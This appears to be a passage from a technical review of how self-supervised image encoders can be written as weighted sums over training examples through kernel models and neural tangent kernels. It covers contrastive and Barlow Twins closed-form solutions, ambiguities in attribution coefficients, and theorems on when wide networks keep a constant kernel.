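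The exact sum is more complicated than the linearised one because its kernel changes with the size of the step, and it includes cross terms between features and higher-order terms in which training examples interact. The network with three parameters shows where these interactions come from. Its first output is $a_1bx$ for positive inputs and positive $b$. In the larger of the two steps considered earlier, $a_1$ rose by 0.3 and $b$ by 0.6, and the kernel's prediction at $x=1$ fell short by their product, 0.18. If two training examples had contributed to the step, each would have moved both parameters, and the product would include terms that depend on both examples and can't be attributed to either alone.

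The exact version therefore loses the simplicity that made the sum attractive, because each example no longer has a single, separate contribution. It also covers only the change from one step, not the complete output of a trained network. Shilton and colleagues offer it as a way to understand what the tangent kernel leaves out, not to produce a readable list of influential images.

### What fails without labels

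The main formula for the coefficients doesn't apply to an encoder trained without labels. In a classifier, $g_i$ compares the prediction for $x_i$ with its label, so given the network's output, the coefficient of example $i$ depends only on that example. A self-supervised loss also has a derivative with respect to each embedding, but that derivative depends on other examples. Under the spectral contrastive loss, for instance, it combines the embedding of the partner view with the embeddings of all the other images. A large coefficient can therefore reflect an image's relation to the rest of the data and doesn't indicate a wrong label or a hard example.

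The stationarity argument fails for SimCLR and Barlow Twins. These losses do not depend on the overall scale of the embeddings, so their gradient with respect to a final linear layer $W$ without a constant term is orthogonal to $W$. Taking the inner product of the stationarity condition with $W$ then leaves $2\lambda\|W\|^2=0$, which holds only at $W=0$, where the losses are undefined. Refitting with this penalty therefore cannot reach the stationary point that the formula requires.

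The signs of the contributions also lose the clear meaning they have for a class logit such as "antelope". A positive contribution to the seventeenth coordinate of an embedding is hard to interpret, particularly when rotating all the embeddings would leave the loss unchanged.

Engel and colleagues' fit also needs labels. One could instead fit a kernel model to the encoder's outputs, which needs no labels, as Tsai and colleagues do for their surrogate derivative. But the coefficients would then measure the kernel model's errors in reproducing those outputs. The fitting loss would be the same for SimCLR and VICReg encoders, so the difference between their objectives could affect the coefficients only through the kernel and the outputs. For the objective to determine the coefficients directly, one has to minimise the self-supervised loss over the kernel model itself, as KREPES does.

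## Kernel self-supervised models with exact decompositions

The simplest way to get coefficients from a self-supervised objective is to train a kernel model instead of a neural network. The user chooses a kernel in advance, such as the Gaussian kernel, which gives a lower similarity to inputs that are farther apart. The user then trains $f(x)=W\phi(x)$ on unlabelled data, where $\phi$ is the kernel's feature map. If the solution is a weighted sum over training examples, that sum is the model itself, so there is no surrogate error. The solution has a closed form for one contrastive loss and for a simplified Barlow Twins loss. This doesn't show whether a trained neural network ends up near such a solution.

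### A contrastive loss without a minimum

Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2023), in *Non-Parametric Representation Learning with Kernels*, work with triplets: an anchor $x_i$, a positive $x_i^+$ (an augmented copy of the anchor) and an independent negative $x_i^-$. Their simplest loss is

$$\mathcal L(W)=\sum_{i=1}^n f(x_i)^\top\big(f(x_i^-)-f(x_i^+)\big).$$

The loss falls as the anchor's embedding aligns more with the positive's than with the negative's. Since $f$ is linear in $W$, the loss is quadratic in $W$, and scaling up the weights can lower it without limit. This happens, for example, with the linear kernel $k(x,x')=x^\top x'$, for which $\phi(x)=x$, and a single triplet with anchor $(1,0)$, positive $(1,0.2)$ and negative $(0,1)$. With one embedding coordinate and $w=(1,0)$, the three embeddings are 1, 1 and 0, and the loss is $-1$. With $w=(10,0)$, the loss is $-100$.

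The usual remedy, a penalty $\lambda\|W\|^2$, does not help because it is quadratic in $W$, like the loss. Either the loss outweighs the penalty and the total still falls to $-\infty$ as $W$ grows, or the penalty outweighs the loss and the best choice is $W=0$, which is collapse. In the example, the switch happens at $\lambda\approx1.14$. Esser and colleagues instead require the rows of $W$ to be orthonormal, meaning that each row has length 1 and is at right angles to the others.

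This constraint ensures that the problem has a solution, but the standard representer proof no longer works. That proof keeps the part $u_r$ of each row of $W$ that lies in the span of the training features and deletes the orthogonal part $v_r$. Each row must have length 1, so deleting a nonzero $v_r$ makes the row too short. The shortened rows may also not be orthogonal to each other, since $\langle u_1,u_2\rangle=-\langle v_1,v_2\rangle$. The projected $W$ has the same loss but no longer satisfies the constraint, so the proof doesn't apply to the constrained problem.

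Esser and colleagues replace the proof with a checkable condition. It uses a relaxed problem in which the rows must lie in the span but need only satisfy $WW^\top\preceq I$, so they can be shorter than unit length but not longer. They show that every minimiser of the original problem lies in the span if and only if every minimiser of the relaxed problem has orthonormal rows. They assume that the loss depends only on the parts of the rows inside the span, and that the feature space has at least $h$ dimensions outside the span, where $h$ is the number of embedding coordinates.

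The condition is needed because a relaxed minimiser may otherwise have a row that is too short. Adding a component outside the span can restore the row's length without changing the loss. The result solves the original problem but is not a sum over training examples.

The two-dimensional example does not meet the assumption about extra dimensions, because the three training inputs span the whole plane. But this also means that every possible $w$ is a combination of the training inputs, so the theorem is unnecessary here.

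### The solution as an eigenvector problem

To find the minimiser, collect the features of all triplets in one symmetric matrix,

$$M=\frac12\sum_i\Big[\phi(x_i)\,d_i^\top+d_i\,\phi(x_i)^\top\Big],\qquad d_i=\phi(x_i^+)-\phi(x_i^-).$$

Multiplying out gives $\mathcal L(W)=-\mathrm{tr}(WMW^\top)$, so the task is to make this trace as large as possible with orthonormal rows. Let $M$ have eigenvalues $\mu_1\ge\mu_2\ge\dots$ and orthonormal eigenvectors $v_1,v_2,\dots$, and let $p_j$ be the squared length of the projection of $v_j$ onto the row space of $W$. Then

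$$\mathrm{tr}(WMW^\top)=\sum_j\mu_j\,p_j,\qquad 0\le p_j\le1,\qquad \sum_jp_j=h.$$

The best allocation puts weight 1 on each of the $h$ largest eigenvalues. The rows of the optimal $W$ are therefore the top $h$ eigenvectors of $M$, up to a rotation among themselves.

In the example, $d=(1,-0.8)$ and

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.4\\-0.4&0\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 1.140 and $-0.140$. The top eigenvector is about $(0.944,-0.331)$. It sends the anchor to 0.944, the positive to 0.877 and the negative to $-0.331$, for a loss of $-1.140$.

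The eigenvector equation also shows when the solution is a sum over training examples. Every output of $M$ is a combination of training features, so if $Mw=\mu w$ with $\mu\neq0$, then $w$ is such a combination itself:

$$w=\frac1{2\mu}\sum_i\Big[\big(f(x_i^+)-f(x_i^-)\big)\phi(x_i)+f(x_i)\,\phi(x_i^+)-f(x_i)\,\phi(x_i^-)\Big].$$

Here $f$ is the embedding coordinate for $w$. An anchor has a large coefficient if its positive and negative are far apart in that coordinate. The coefficients of the positive and negative depend on where the anchor lies, and they are equal in size and opposite in sign.

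The argument fails if the embedding has more coordinates than $M$ has positive eigenvalues. Suppose the inputs in the example have two further coordinates, both zero for all three training inputs, and the embedding has two coordinates. Keeping both rows in the span gives a loss of $-(1.140-0.140)=-1$. Using the top eigenvector for one row and a direction outside the span for the other gives a lower loss of $-1.140$. The second embedding coordinate is then zero on the whole training set, but it can take any value on a new input with nonzero entries in the extra coordinates, and the training examples do not determine that value. Esser and colleagues assume that the top $h$ eigenvalues are non-negative. If one of them is zero, their formula still gives a minimiser, but other minimisers lie outside the span.

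For most kernels nobody can write down $M$, because the feature space is too large. The closed-form theorem uses only similarities. Let $\Psi$ be the matrix whose columns are the $n$ anchor features and the $n$ differences $\phi(x_i^-)-\phi(x_i^+)$, write $W^\top=\Psi A$, and let $G=\Psi^\top\Psi$. The problem becomes

$$\max_A\ \mathrm{tr}(A^\top\Psi^\top M\Psi A)\quad\text{subject to}\quad A^\top GA\preceq I .$$

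Substituting $A=G^{-1/2}A_2$ turns this into an ordinary eigenvector problem for $G^{-1/2}\Psi^\top M\Psi\,G^{-1/2}$, a matrix of size $2n\times2n$ whose entries come entirely from kernel values.

The same paper covers the spectral contrastive loss, with one negative per anchor and a norm penalty. This problem has no closed-form solution, so Esser and colleagues run gradient descent on the embeddings of the $3n$ training inputs. If $Z$ holds these embeddings as columns and the kernel matrix $K$ is invertible, the coefficients are the columns of $ZK^{-1}$ and the penalty equals $\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(ZK^{-1}Z^\top)$.

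However, the penalty must not be too small. If a single anchor and its positive move together towards infinity while every other embedding stays at zero, the squared term stays at zero, and both the reward for alignment and the penalty grow quadratically. Below a certain $\lambda$, which depends on $K$, the reward exceeds the penalty and the loss has no minimum.

### How well the kernel embeddings classify

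Esser and colleagues tested how useful the embeddings were on four small datasets: synthetic concentric circles, synthetic cubes, the Iris flower measurements and the Ionosphere radar data. They used half of each dataset without labels, 5% with labels and 45% for testing, and embedded all the points in two dimensions. They gave each test point the majority label of its three nearest labelled neighbours. They tried Gaussian, Laplacian, linear and ReLU kernels and averaged the results over five splits.

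On every dataset, at least one embedding gave better accuracy than the original features. This is a fairly lenient criterion because it takes the best result from several methods and four kernels, and 5% of Iris is only about seven flowers. Accuracy depended heavily on the kernel, and no method was consistently best. The new methods did about as well as or better than kernel PCA, which finds the directions of greatest variance in the feature space without using augmentation. On CIFAR-10 and on two classes of MNIST digits, the kernel models matched or beat one-hidden-layer networks trained to minimise similar losses.

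These results suggest that kernel models learn reasonably well on small problems. Esser and colleagues did not test the decomposition as an explanation, since they neither ranked training examples by coefficient nor removed any.

### Barlow Twins with a kernel

Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, solve a simplified Barlow Twins loss. They set the weight on the off-diagonal terms to 1, drop the centring and rescaling of the embeddings, and average over the two orders of each pair of views. For views $x_i$ and $x_i'$ of image $i$, let

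$$\Gamma=\frac1{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i')^\top+\phi(x_i')\phi(x_i)^\top\Big],\qquad \mathcal L(W)=\|W\Gamma W^\top-I\|_F^2,$$

where the subscript $F$ means that one sums the squares of all the entries. This loss cannot fall below zero, and it reaches zero whenever $\Gamma$ has at least $h$ positive eigenvalues. If $\gamma_j$ is a positive eigenvalue with unit eigenvector $u_j$, the row $u_j/\sqrt{\gamma_j}$ contributes exactly 1 to the diagonal of $W\Gamma W^\top$, and rows from different eigenvectors contribute nothing off the diagonal.

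Any $h$ eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues will therefore do, which leaves many solutions with zero loss. Their squared norm is $\sum_j1/\gamma_j$, so the cheapest choice is the top $h$. Simon and colleagues show that the solutions of smallest norm are exactly

$$W=Q\begin{pmatrix}u_1^\top/\sqrt{\gamma_1}\\ \vdots\\ u_h^\top/\sqrt{\gamma_h}\end{pmatrix},$$

with $Q$ any orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection). They assume that $\gamma_h$ is positive and strictly larger than $\gamma_{h+1}$; a tie would leave the choice of directions open as well. The ordinary representer argument works here, because deleting the part of $W$ outside the span keeps the loss at zero and reduces the norm.

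Taking $Q=I$ and using $\Gamma u_j=\gamma_ju_j$ gives the weighted sum for coordinate $j$:

$$f_j(x)=\frac1{2n\gamma_j}\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[f_j(x_i')\,k(x_i,x)+f_j(x_i)\,k(x_i',x)\Big].$$

Each view's coefficient is its partner's embedding, up to a constant. A training image has a large coefficient if its other view has an embedding far from zero, so images that are extreme along the learned directions tend to rank high. If the only pair is the anchor and the positive from the earlier example, the top eigenvector is $(0.995,0.099)$. The coefficients are 0.500 for the anchor and 0.490 for the positive. The input $(0,1)$ has an embedding of 0.098, whereas the contrastive solution mapped it to $-0.331$.

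The original loss does not depend on the scale of $W$, so it has no solution of smallest norm. Dropping the rescaling fixes this. The drawback of also dropping the centring is that a coordinate that equals 1 for every input now satisfies its diagonal condition, though the off-diagonal terms still prevent a second coordinate from doing the same.

This solution differs from kernel PCA on uncentred features only because augmentation makes the two views of an image differ. If the two views of every image were identical, $\Gamma$ would be the average of $\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top$, and the method would find the same directions as kernel PCA.

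### Learning one direction at a time

Simon and colleagues also work out how gradient descent reaches this solution. Suppose that the rows of $W$ start out along the top eigenvectors with small lengths $s_j(0)$. In the limit of very small steps, their directions stay fixed and each length follows its own equation,

$$\frac{ds_j}{dt}=4\gamma_js_j\,(1-\gamma_js_j^2).$$

While $s_j$ is small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to $\gamma_j$. It then levels off at $1/\sqrt{\gamma_j}$. The rise comes at about

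$$\tau_j=\frac{-\log\!\big(\gamma_js_j(0)^2\big)}{8\gamma_j}.$$

With $s_j(0)=0.001$, a direction with eigenvalue 1 appears at time 1.73 and one with eigenvalue 0.5 at time 3.63. The quantity $\gamma_js_j^2$ rises from 10% to 90% of its final value in about 0.55 units of time for the first direction and 1.10 for the second, so the two rises barely overlap. At each rise, the loss drops by 1 and the embedding gains one dimension.

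Simon and colleagues argue that the path from a general small starting matrix stays close to one of these special paths. Their derivation is informal, and they check it numerically on a linear model trained on crops of 500 CIFAR-10 images. The starting matrix can't be zero, because the gradient vanishes at $W=0$ and training never begins. It also has to lie in the span for the weighted sum to be exact.

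Within one direction, training changes the coefficients' common scale but not their proportions. A ranking of training examples can change during training because it combines several directions, which the model learns at different times. If training stops early, the ranking reflects only the directions with the largest eigenvalues.

Simon and colleagues then looked for steps in neural networks, where the theory does not strictly apply:

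- A network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units, trained on 50 CIFAR-10 images with the simplified loss, showed the steps.
- So did ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, trained on the STL-10 image collection with Barlow Twins, SimCLR and VICReg, when the initial weights were small.
- With ordinary initial weights and learning rates, the eigenvalues of the embeddings still moved from a low group to a high group, though for Barlow Twins and VICReg perhaps a few at a time.
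- With BYOL they did not immediately see steps.

In the small-weight runs, the steps also appeared in the layers below the projection head, although the theory describes only the head's output. The steps appear with one contrastive and two non-contrastive losses, so they do not distinguish the two families. They are also weaker evidence than a match with the closed-form embedding would be, because many different embeddings could gain dimensions one at a time.

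### Where the two solutions agree

Both solutions take the top eigenvectors of a matrix that compares the features of an image with those of its augmented copy. In their 2025 review, Esser and colleagues describe this as the general pattern for kernel versions of self-supervised losses, where the matrix depends on the loss. Here the contrastive matrix $M$ subtracts a term for the negatives and $\Gamma$ does not.

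That difference can be smaller than it looks. Suppose that the negatives are independent random draws and that anchors, positives and negatives all have the same average feature vector $m$. As the number of triplets grows, the negative term in $M/n$ approaches $mm^\top$, so

$$\frac1nM\;\to\;\Gamma-mm^\top .$$

Centring the features subtracts $mm^\top$ from $\Gamma$, and the original Barlow Twins loss centres its embeddings. In this idealised case, the explicit negatives in the contrastive loss only remove the mean, so the loss selects the same $h$ directions as a centred version of the simplified Barlow Twins loss, provided the top $h$ eigenvalues are positive.

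The two solutions still scale the directions differently. The contrastive solution gives every direction a row of length 1, while Barlow Twins divides direction $j$ by $\sqrt{\gamma_j}$, which enlarges the weak directions. This doesn't affect an unregularised linear classifier, which can undo the scaling, but it can completely change a ranking of training examples. Suppose two directions have eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, and two training examples have contrastive coefficients $(1,0.2)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$. The first example has the longer vector, at 1.02 against 0.71. Under Barlow Twins the coefficients become $(1,2)$ and $(0.5,5)$, with lengths 2.24 and 5.02, so the second example now has the longer vector. Models trained with the two objectives can therefore rank training examples differently even if they learned the same directions.

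Another result in Esser and colleagues' review also suggests that it is hard to attribute a property of an embedding to the loss alone when the augmentation was free to vary. For any embedding that the kernel model can express, subject to some conditions on rank, there is an augmentation for which a regularised spectral contrastive loss learns that embedding, and a different one for which Barlow Twins learns it. Both hold up to an affine transformation (a linear map plus a constant). These augmentations act on the feature vectors $\phi(x)$, so they may not correspond to anything one could do to a photograph.

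### Several lists of credit for one embedding

An exact sum need not be the only exact sum. In the contrastive example, the direction $(0.944,-0.331)$ equals $0.944$ times the anchor minus $0.331$ times the negative. It also equals $0.944$ times the positive minus $0.520$ times the negative. Both lists give the same embedding for every possible input, yet the positive is absent from one and the anchor from the other. The cause is a linear dependence among the three inputs,

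$$(1,0)-(1,0.2)+0.2\,(0,1)=(0,0),$$

any multiple of which one can add to the coefficients for free. The table gives five of the infinitely many lists.

| How one chooses the list | Anchor | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the positive | 0.944 | 0 | −0.331 |
| Leave out the anchor | 0 | 0.944 | −0.520 |
| Leave out the negative | 2.599 | −1.655 | 0 |
| Use the eigenvector equation | 0.530 | 0.414 | −0.414 |
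| Minimise the sum of squared coefficients | 0.514 | 0.430 | −0.417 |

The positive's coefficient ranges from $-1.655$ to $0.944$, so even its sign is not determined. Multiplying the coefficients by the similarity to a query does not make the contributions unique either. For the input $(1,1)$, whose embedding is 0.613, the anchor contributes 0.944 and the negative $-0.331$ in the list without the positive. In the list without the anchor, the positive contributes 1.132 and the negative $-0.520$.

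A full-rank kernel matrix $K$ removes this ambiguity. The matrix of coefficients $\alpha$ and the matrix of training embeddings $Z$ satisfy $\alpha K=Z$, so the only solution is $\alpha=ZK^{-1}$. The Gaussian kernel has a full-rank matrix whenever the training inputs are all distinct. The linear kernel's matrix is singular if there are more training inputs than input coordinates, as in the example. For a singular matrix, Simon and colleagues use the pseudoinverse, which gives the coefficients with the smallest sum of squares. This is a sensible convention, though the loss gives no reason to prefer it.

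Even when full rank makes the coefficients unique, a tiny change in the embedding can alter them drastically, because the two inputs in a positive pair are similar by design. If the feature vectors of two views differ by a vector of length 0.01, moving one unit of weight from one view to the other changes a query's embedding by at most 0.01 times the length of the query's feature vector. Summing the contributions of all views of an image before ranking would remove much of this instability, but not the part caused by near-duplicate images.

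### Rotating the embeddings

Even with a full-rank kernel matrix, a further ambiguity remains that depends on the objective. The SimCLR and spectral contrastive losses do not change when all embeddings rotate by the same $Q$. Neither do the simple contrastive and simplified Barlow Twins losses, which is why $Q$ appears in the closed form above.

The standard non-contrastive losses treat individual coordinates as special, and Simon and colleagues note that VICReg lacks this symmetry, as does Barlow Twins when the off-diagonal weight $\lambda$ differs from 1. Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, and that their correlations across the two views are 1 and 0.6. Rotating it by 45 degrees changes the cross-correlation matrix as follows:

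$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.6\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The sign of the off-diagonal entries depends on the direction of the rotation. At $\lambda=1$, the Barlow Twins loss is 0.16 before and after the rotation. At the standard setting, $\lambda=0.0051$, it falls from 0.16 to about 0.08, so minimizing the loss favors spreading the noise over both coordinates. For VICReg, if the coordinates have variances 1.5 and 0.5, the same rotation makes both variances 1, which removes the variance penalty but creates a covariance penalty.

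Rotating the embeddings also rotates the coefficients. A coefficient of $(3,4)$ can become $(5,0)$, so there is no meaningful way to say which training examples contribute most to the first coordinate of a SimCLR embedding. Rotation doesn't change the lengths of the coefficient vectors or the angles between them, so training examples can still be ranked by length. SimCLR's loss doesn't depend on the scale of the embeddings, so only the relative lengths are meaningful for SimCLR.

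The length of the difference between two coefficients is meaningful only if both come from the same solution. If one training run gives an example the coefficient $(1,0)$ and another gives it $(0,1)$, the difference has length 1.41, even if the two models are identical up to a rotation. Comparing coefficients across runs therefore requires first finding the rotation that best aligns them. The distance between a coefficient and a fixed starting value has the same problem, because rotating the final solution changes this distance without changing the loss.

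## When wide self-supervised networks behave like kernel models

The weighted sums of the previous section are exact, but only for kernel models trained in place of a network. They would also describe a network if its tangent kernel hardly changed during training. To see why, suppose the network trains by gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. At time $t$, let $K_t$ be the eNTK and let $g_i(t)$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the embedding of training input $x_i$. Adding up all the small changes to the embedding of $x$ between time 0 and time $T$ gives

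$$f(x;\theta_T)=f(x;\theta_0)-\sum_{i=1}^n\int_0^T K_t(x,x_i)\,g_i(t)\,dt .$$

This holds for any differentiable network, but the kernel inside the integral keeps changing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this moving kernel, not its infinite-width limit, directly controls how fast a given network's training error falls. If $K_t$ stays close to $K_0$, it comes out of the integral, and

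$$f(x;\theta_T)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\sum_{i=1}^n K_0(x,x_i)\,\beta_i,\qquad \beta_i=-\int_0^T g_i(t)\,dt .$$

The coefficients $\beta_i$ then come from the network's own training, so they don't require a second fit. The random initial embedding $f(x;\theta_0)$ remains as an offset that can't be attributed to any training example.

### Why a wide network's kernel can stay constant

Consider a network with one hidden layer of $M$ neurons,

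$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt M}\sum_{m=1}^M w_m\,\sigma(v_m^\top x),$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function and the initial weights are independent standard normal numbers. The derivative with respect to each weight has a size of about $1/\sqrt M$. There are on the order of $M$ weights, so the whole gradient has a length that neither grows nor shrinks with $M$. The second derivatives connect only weights of the same neuron, and they too have a size of about $1/\sqrt M$. Moving the parameters a fixed distance therefore changes the gradient less and less as the network gets wider.

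Fleissner, Anil and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *Infinite Width Limits of Self Supervised Neural Networks*, break the argument for a constant kernel into three facts:

1. Within a distance $R$ of the initial parameters, the Hessian of each output (here, its matrix of second derivatives with respect to the parameters) has a norm of order $R/\sqrt M$.
2. If that norm is at most $\epsilon$ and the gradients have length at most $c_0$, no entry of the kernel changes by more than $2\epsilon c_0R$.
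3. Training finishes within a distance $R$ that does not depend on $M$.

Together, these three facts limit the change in the kernel to order $R^2/\sqrt M$. The first two hold for every loss, but the third depends on the loss.

With squared loss the third fact follows from a short calculation. Let $r$ be the vector of differences between the outputs and their targets, and let the loss be $\tfrac12\|r\|^2$. Under gradient flow $dr/dt=-K_tr$, so if the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix stays above some $\lambda>0$, $\|r\|$ falls at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda t}$. The parameters move at a speed of at most $\|J\|\,\|r\|$, where $J$ now stacks the gradients of all training inputs. The total distance is then at most

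$$\int_0^\infty\|J\|\,\|r(0)\|\,e^{-\lambda t}\,dt=\frac{\|J\|\,\|r(0)\|}{\lambda},$$

with $\|J\|$ at its largest value along the way. None of these quantities grows with the width. The argument looks circular, because it assumes that the kernel changes little in order to keep $\lambda$ positive. But in a wide enough network the parameters would have to travel much farther than this to halve the smallest eigenvalue, and training ends first.

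The calculation works because the gradient with respect to the outputs is $r$, which is zero only when the loss is zero. Self-supervised losses have no targets and often lack this property. Some have zero gradient at a collapsed embedding, where training can stall, and others have no minimum, so the parameters never stop changing.

### Barlow Twins with one hidden layer

Fleissner and colleagues prove the third fact for the simplified Barlow Twins loss, which Simon and colleagues solved in closed form for kernel models. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and a smooth, bounded activation with a bounded derivative, such as tanh. It assumes gradient flow on fixed pairs of views, unit-length inputs, a positive definite initial kernel matrix, and an initial loss below 1. With high probability over the initial weights, the kernel of a sufficiently wide network changes by at most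 order $R^2/\sqrt M$ before the loss falls below a chosen tolerance. They give a similar argument for ReLU, but admit it isn't fully rigorous because the derivative is undefined at zero.

The proof first fixes a time $T$ and shows that, up to then, the parameters move at a speed of at most some $\kappa$ that doesn't depend on the width. This bound is hard to prove because the loss controls only products such as $f(x_i)f(x_i')$, so one view's embedding could grow while the other's shrinks. Fleissner and colleagues therefore bound the output weights first and then the embeddings. They then show that the loss reaches the tolerance by a time $T$ that is also independent of width, so the parameters have moved a distance of at most $\kappa T$ by then.

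The condition on the initial loss keeps training away from collapse. With a single embedding coordinate, the loss is $(C-1)^2$, where $C$ is the average of $f(x_i)f(x_i')$ over the $n$ pairs. If the loss starts at 0.81, $C$ can never fall below 0.1, because gradient flow doesn't increase the loss. The proof shows that the loss then decreases at a relative rate of at least $4\lambda(1-\sqrt{0.81})/n=0.4\lambda/n$, where $\lambda$ is again the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel matrix, so it takes at most about $28n/\lambda$ units of time to reach $10^{-5}$. If the loss started closer to 1, $C$ could be closer to 0, and the guaranteed rate would shrink towards zero.

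This condition is very hard to meet for an embedding with many coordinates. An embedding close to zero has a loss of about $h$, or 512 for 512 coordinates. For the loss to be below 1 before training starts, the network must already nearly satisfy the objective. Fleissner and colleagues think the condition is probably unnecessary. They show that a linearised network converges exponentially if all eigenvalues of its initial cross-moment matrix (the matrix that the loss compares with the identity) lie strictly between 0 and 1. They add that wide ReLU networks can also meet the original condition if the first layer's initial weights are rescaled.

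The theorem doesn't give a useful estimate of what width is sufficient. The bound on the embeddings may grow exponentially with $T$, and $T$ grows with the number of images, so the width the proof requires could grow exponentially with the size of the dataset.

An experiment supports the theorem well beyond the range of widths for which it was proven. Fleissner and colleagues trained tanh networks on 10 to 1,000 MNIST digits, with widths from 10 to 10,000, until the loss fell below $10^{-5}$. Whatever the number of digits, the kernel hardly changed once the hidden layer had about 1,000 neurons. The number of epochs to convergence stopped depending on the width, and wider networks ended closer to a kernel model trained with $K_0$. None of these runs enforced the condition on the initial loss. However, the main runs used only one embedding coordinate and one hidden layer, so these networks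 were far simpler than a 50-layer image encoder.

A constant kernel also doesn't guarantee that training finds the closed-form solution, which is one of many with zero loss. Simon and colleagues proved that gradient descent reaches this solution from specially aligned starting weights, but their argument for other small starting weights is informal. Fleissner and colleagues note that nobody has shown that a linearised network reaches it from general starting weights. So even an infinitely wide network might end up with different coefficients from those in the formula.

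### Contrastive losses: dot products and cosines

Anil, Esser and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *When can we Approximate Wide Contrastive Models with Neural Tangent Kernels*, prove that the kernel does not stay constant for every loss. Their counterexample uses the simple contrastive loss from the previous section, averaged over triplets and without the orthonormality constraint. The network has one input, one output and no nonlinearity, so $f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt M}\sum_m w_mv_mx$. The data enter only through the number $c=\frac1n\sum_i x_i(x_i^+-x_i^-)$, which is positive for a suitable dataset. Now let

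$$S=\frac1M\sum_m w_mv_m,\qquad P=\frac1M\sum_m(w_m^2+v_m^2).$$

The output is $\sqrt M\,S\,x$ and the eNTK is $P\,x\,x'$. Under gradient flow,

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=2c\,S\,P,\qquad \frac{dP}{dt}=8c\,S^2 .$$

Each quantity speeds up the growth of the other, and both become infinite at a finite time. With typical starting values of $P\approx2$ and $S\approx\pm1/\sqrt M$, that time is about $\log(4M)/(8c)$. For $c=1$, this is 1.3 at a width of 10,000 and 1.9 at a width of one million, so extra width delays the divergence only slightly. Anil and colleagues prove that for some dataset the divergence happens before time $\log M$, with probability at least $1-25/\sqrt M$. Time here means time under gradient flow, although they sometimes describe it as a number of gradient steps.

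The same equations show when the kernel starts to change. Under them, $P^2-4S^2$ stays constant, so $P\approx2\sqrt{1+S^2}$. For a width of 10,000 and an input of 1, the kernel is only 0.5% above its initial value when the output is 10 ($S=0.1$), but 41% above it when the output is 100. The kernel therefore stays nearly constant until the outputs are about as large as $\sqrt M$. With a fixed kernel, the outputs would also grow to infinity under this loss, but exponentially rather than in finite time. The third fact fails because the loss has no minimum where the parameters could stop.

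Cosine similarity divides by the lengths of the embeddings, so making them longer doesn't by itself lower the loss. For losses based on cosine similarity, Anil and colleagues prove that the kernel changes by at most order $M^{-1/6}(\log M)^3$ during the first $M^{1/6}$ steps of gradient descent. They again assume one hidden layer and a smooth activation, and they add a small constant $\delta$ to each length to avoid dividing by zero.

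SimCLR uses cosine similarity, so the guarantee applies to it, but only for a small part of its training. The guarantee covers four steps at a width of 10,000 and ten at a width of one million. Anil and colleagues note that the exponent relating steps to width can be anything below $1/4$, which would still allow no more than 31 steps for a million neurons. Leaving out constants, the bound on the kernel change rises with the width $M$ until $M$ is about 66 million. The constants matter too, because the width that this form of the theorem requires grows as $1/\delta^3$. Whether the kernel stays constant until SimCLR converges is an open question.

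As with Barlow Twins, the experimental results are stronger than the proven ones. On 1,000 MNIST digits, with cosine similarity, the change in the kernel fell roughly as $1/\sqrt M$ and stayed small for longer than the theorem guarantees. Networks with three hidden layers behaved similarly. With dot products, the kernel moved far from its initial value within a few epochs, regardless of width. These runs used the simple linear loss with one positive and one negative per image, not SimCLR's logarithm of summed exponentials, so they are more direct evidence for the role of normalisation than for a claim about SimCLR itself.

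Whether a wide network's kernel stays constant seems to depend more on whether the loss stops the parameters within a distance that doesn't depend on the width than on whether the loss uses dot products or cosines. Anil and colleagues divide the losses by dot products and cosines, which puts contrastive losses on both sides. The Barlow Twins theorem suggests that this division isn't quite right. The simplified Barlow Twins loss uses unnormalised products of embeddings, but its kernel stays constant because the loss pulls those products towards fixed values.

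On that view, the spectral contrastive loss is an intermediate case, since it uses dot products but its squared term discourages large ones. Neither theorem applies to it, because the counterexample requires a linear loss and the positive result requires cosines. The theorems don't cover VICReg or BYOL either, though Fleissner and colleagues name VICReg as a natural next step. These theorems therefore give no basis for treating a kernel decomposition as faithful for non-contrastive encoders and unfaithful for contrastive ones, or the reverse.

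Anil and colleagues also ask whether a trained contrastive network finds the principal components of a fixed matrix, as the kernel model did. They make the columns of the output weight matrix orthonormal and modify the cosine loss so that, for fixed hidden features, the best output weights are the top eigenvectors of a matrix built from those features. After $t$ steps, this matrix has changed by at most order $t/\sqrt M$. If there is a clear gap between the last eigenvalue used and the next one, the embeddings from the initial and later matrices are therefore close up to a rotation. This result compares two eigenvector solutions but doesn't show that gradient descent reaches either.

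### The kernel before training and the kernel after it

All these theorems concern the claim that the kernel at initialisation predicts how the network will train. Decompositions of real encoders usually rely on a different claim, that the kernel after training supplies good features for a new fit. Only the first claim requires the kernel to stay nearly constant during training. If the kernel did stay constant, the second claim would lose most of its appeal, because the kernel after training would be nearly the same as the initial one, which comes from random weights and contains nothing the network learned about which images are alike.

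There is a simple reason to expect the trained kernel to be useful. If the network ends in a linear layer, $f(x)=W\phi(x)$, then the gradients with respect to $W$ contain the last-layer features $\phi(x)$. The trained embedding is therefore exactly linear in the tangent features. In the network with three parameters,

$$J(x)\begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}x&0&2x\\0&x&-x\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2x\\-x\end{pmatrix},$$

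which is the network's own output for positive inputs. No Taylor expansion is involved, and the network can have any width.

So a kernel model built on the trained eNTK can represent the trained embedding, but fitting the model may not recover it. Minimising a self-supervised loss over the kernel model may lead to a different minimum, and restricting the sum to a few landmarks may exclude the original embedding. The match between the fitted model and the encoder has to be measured in each case.

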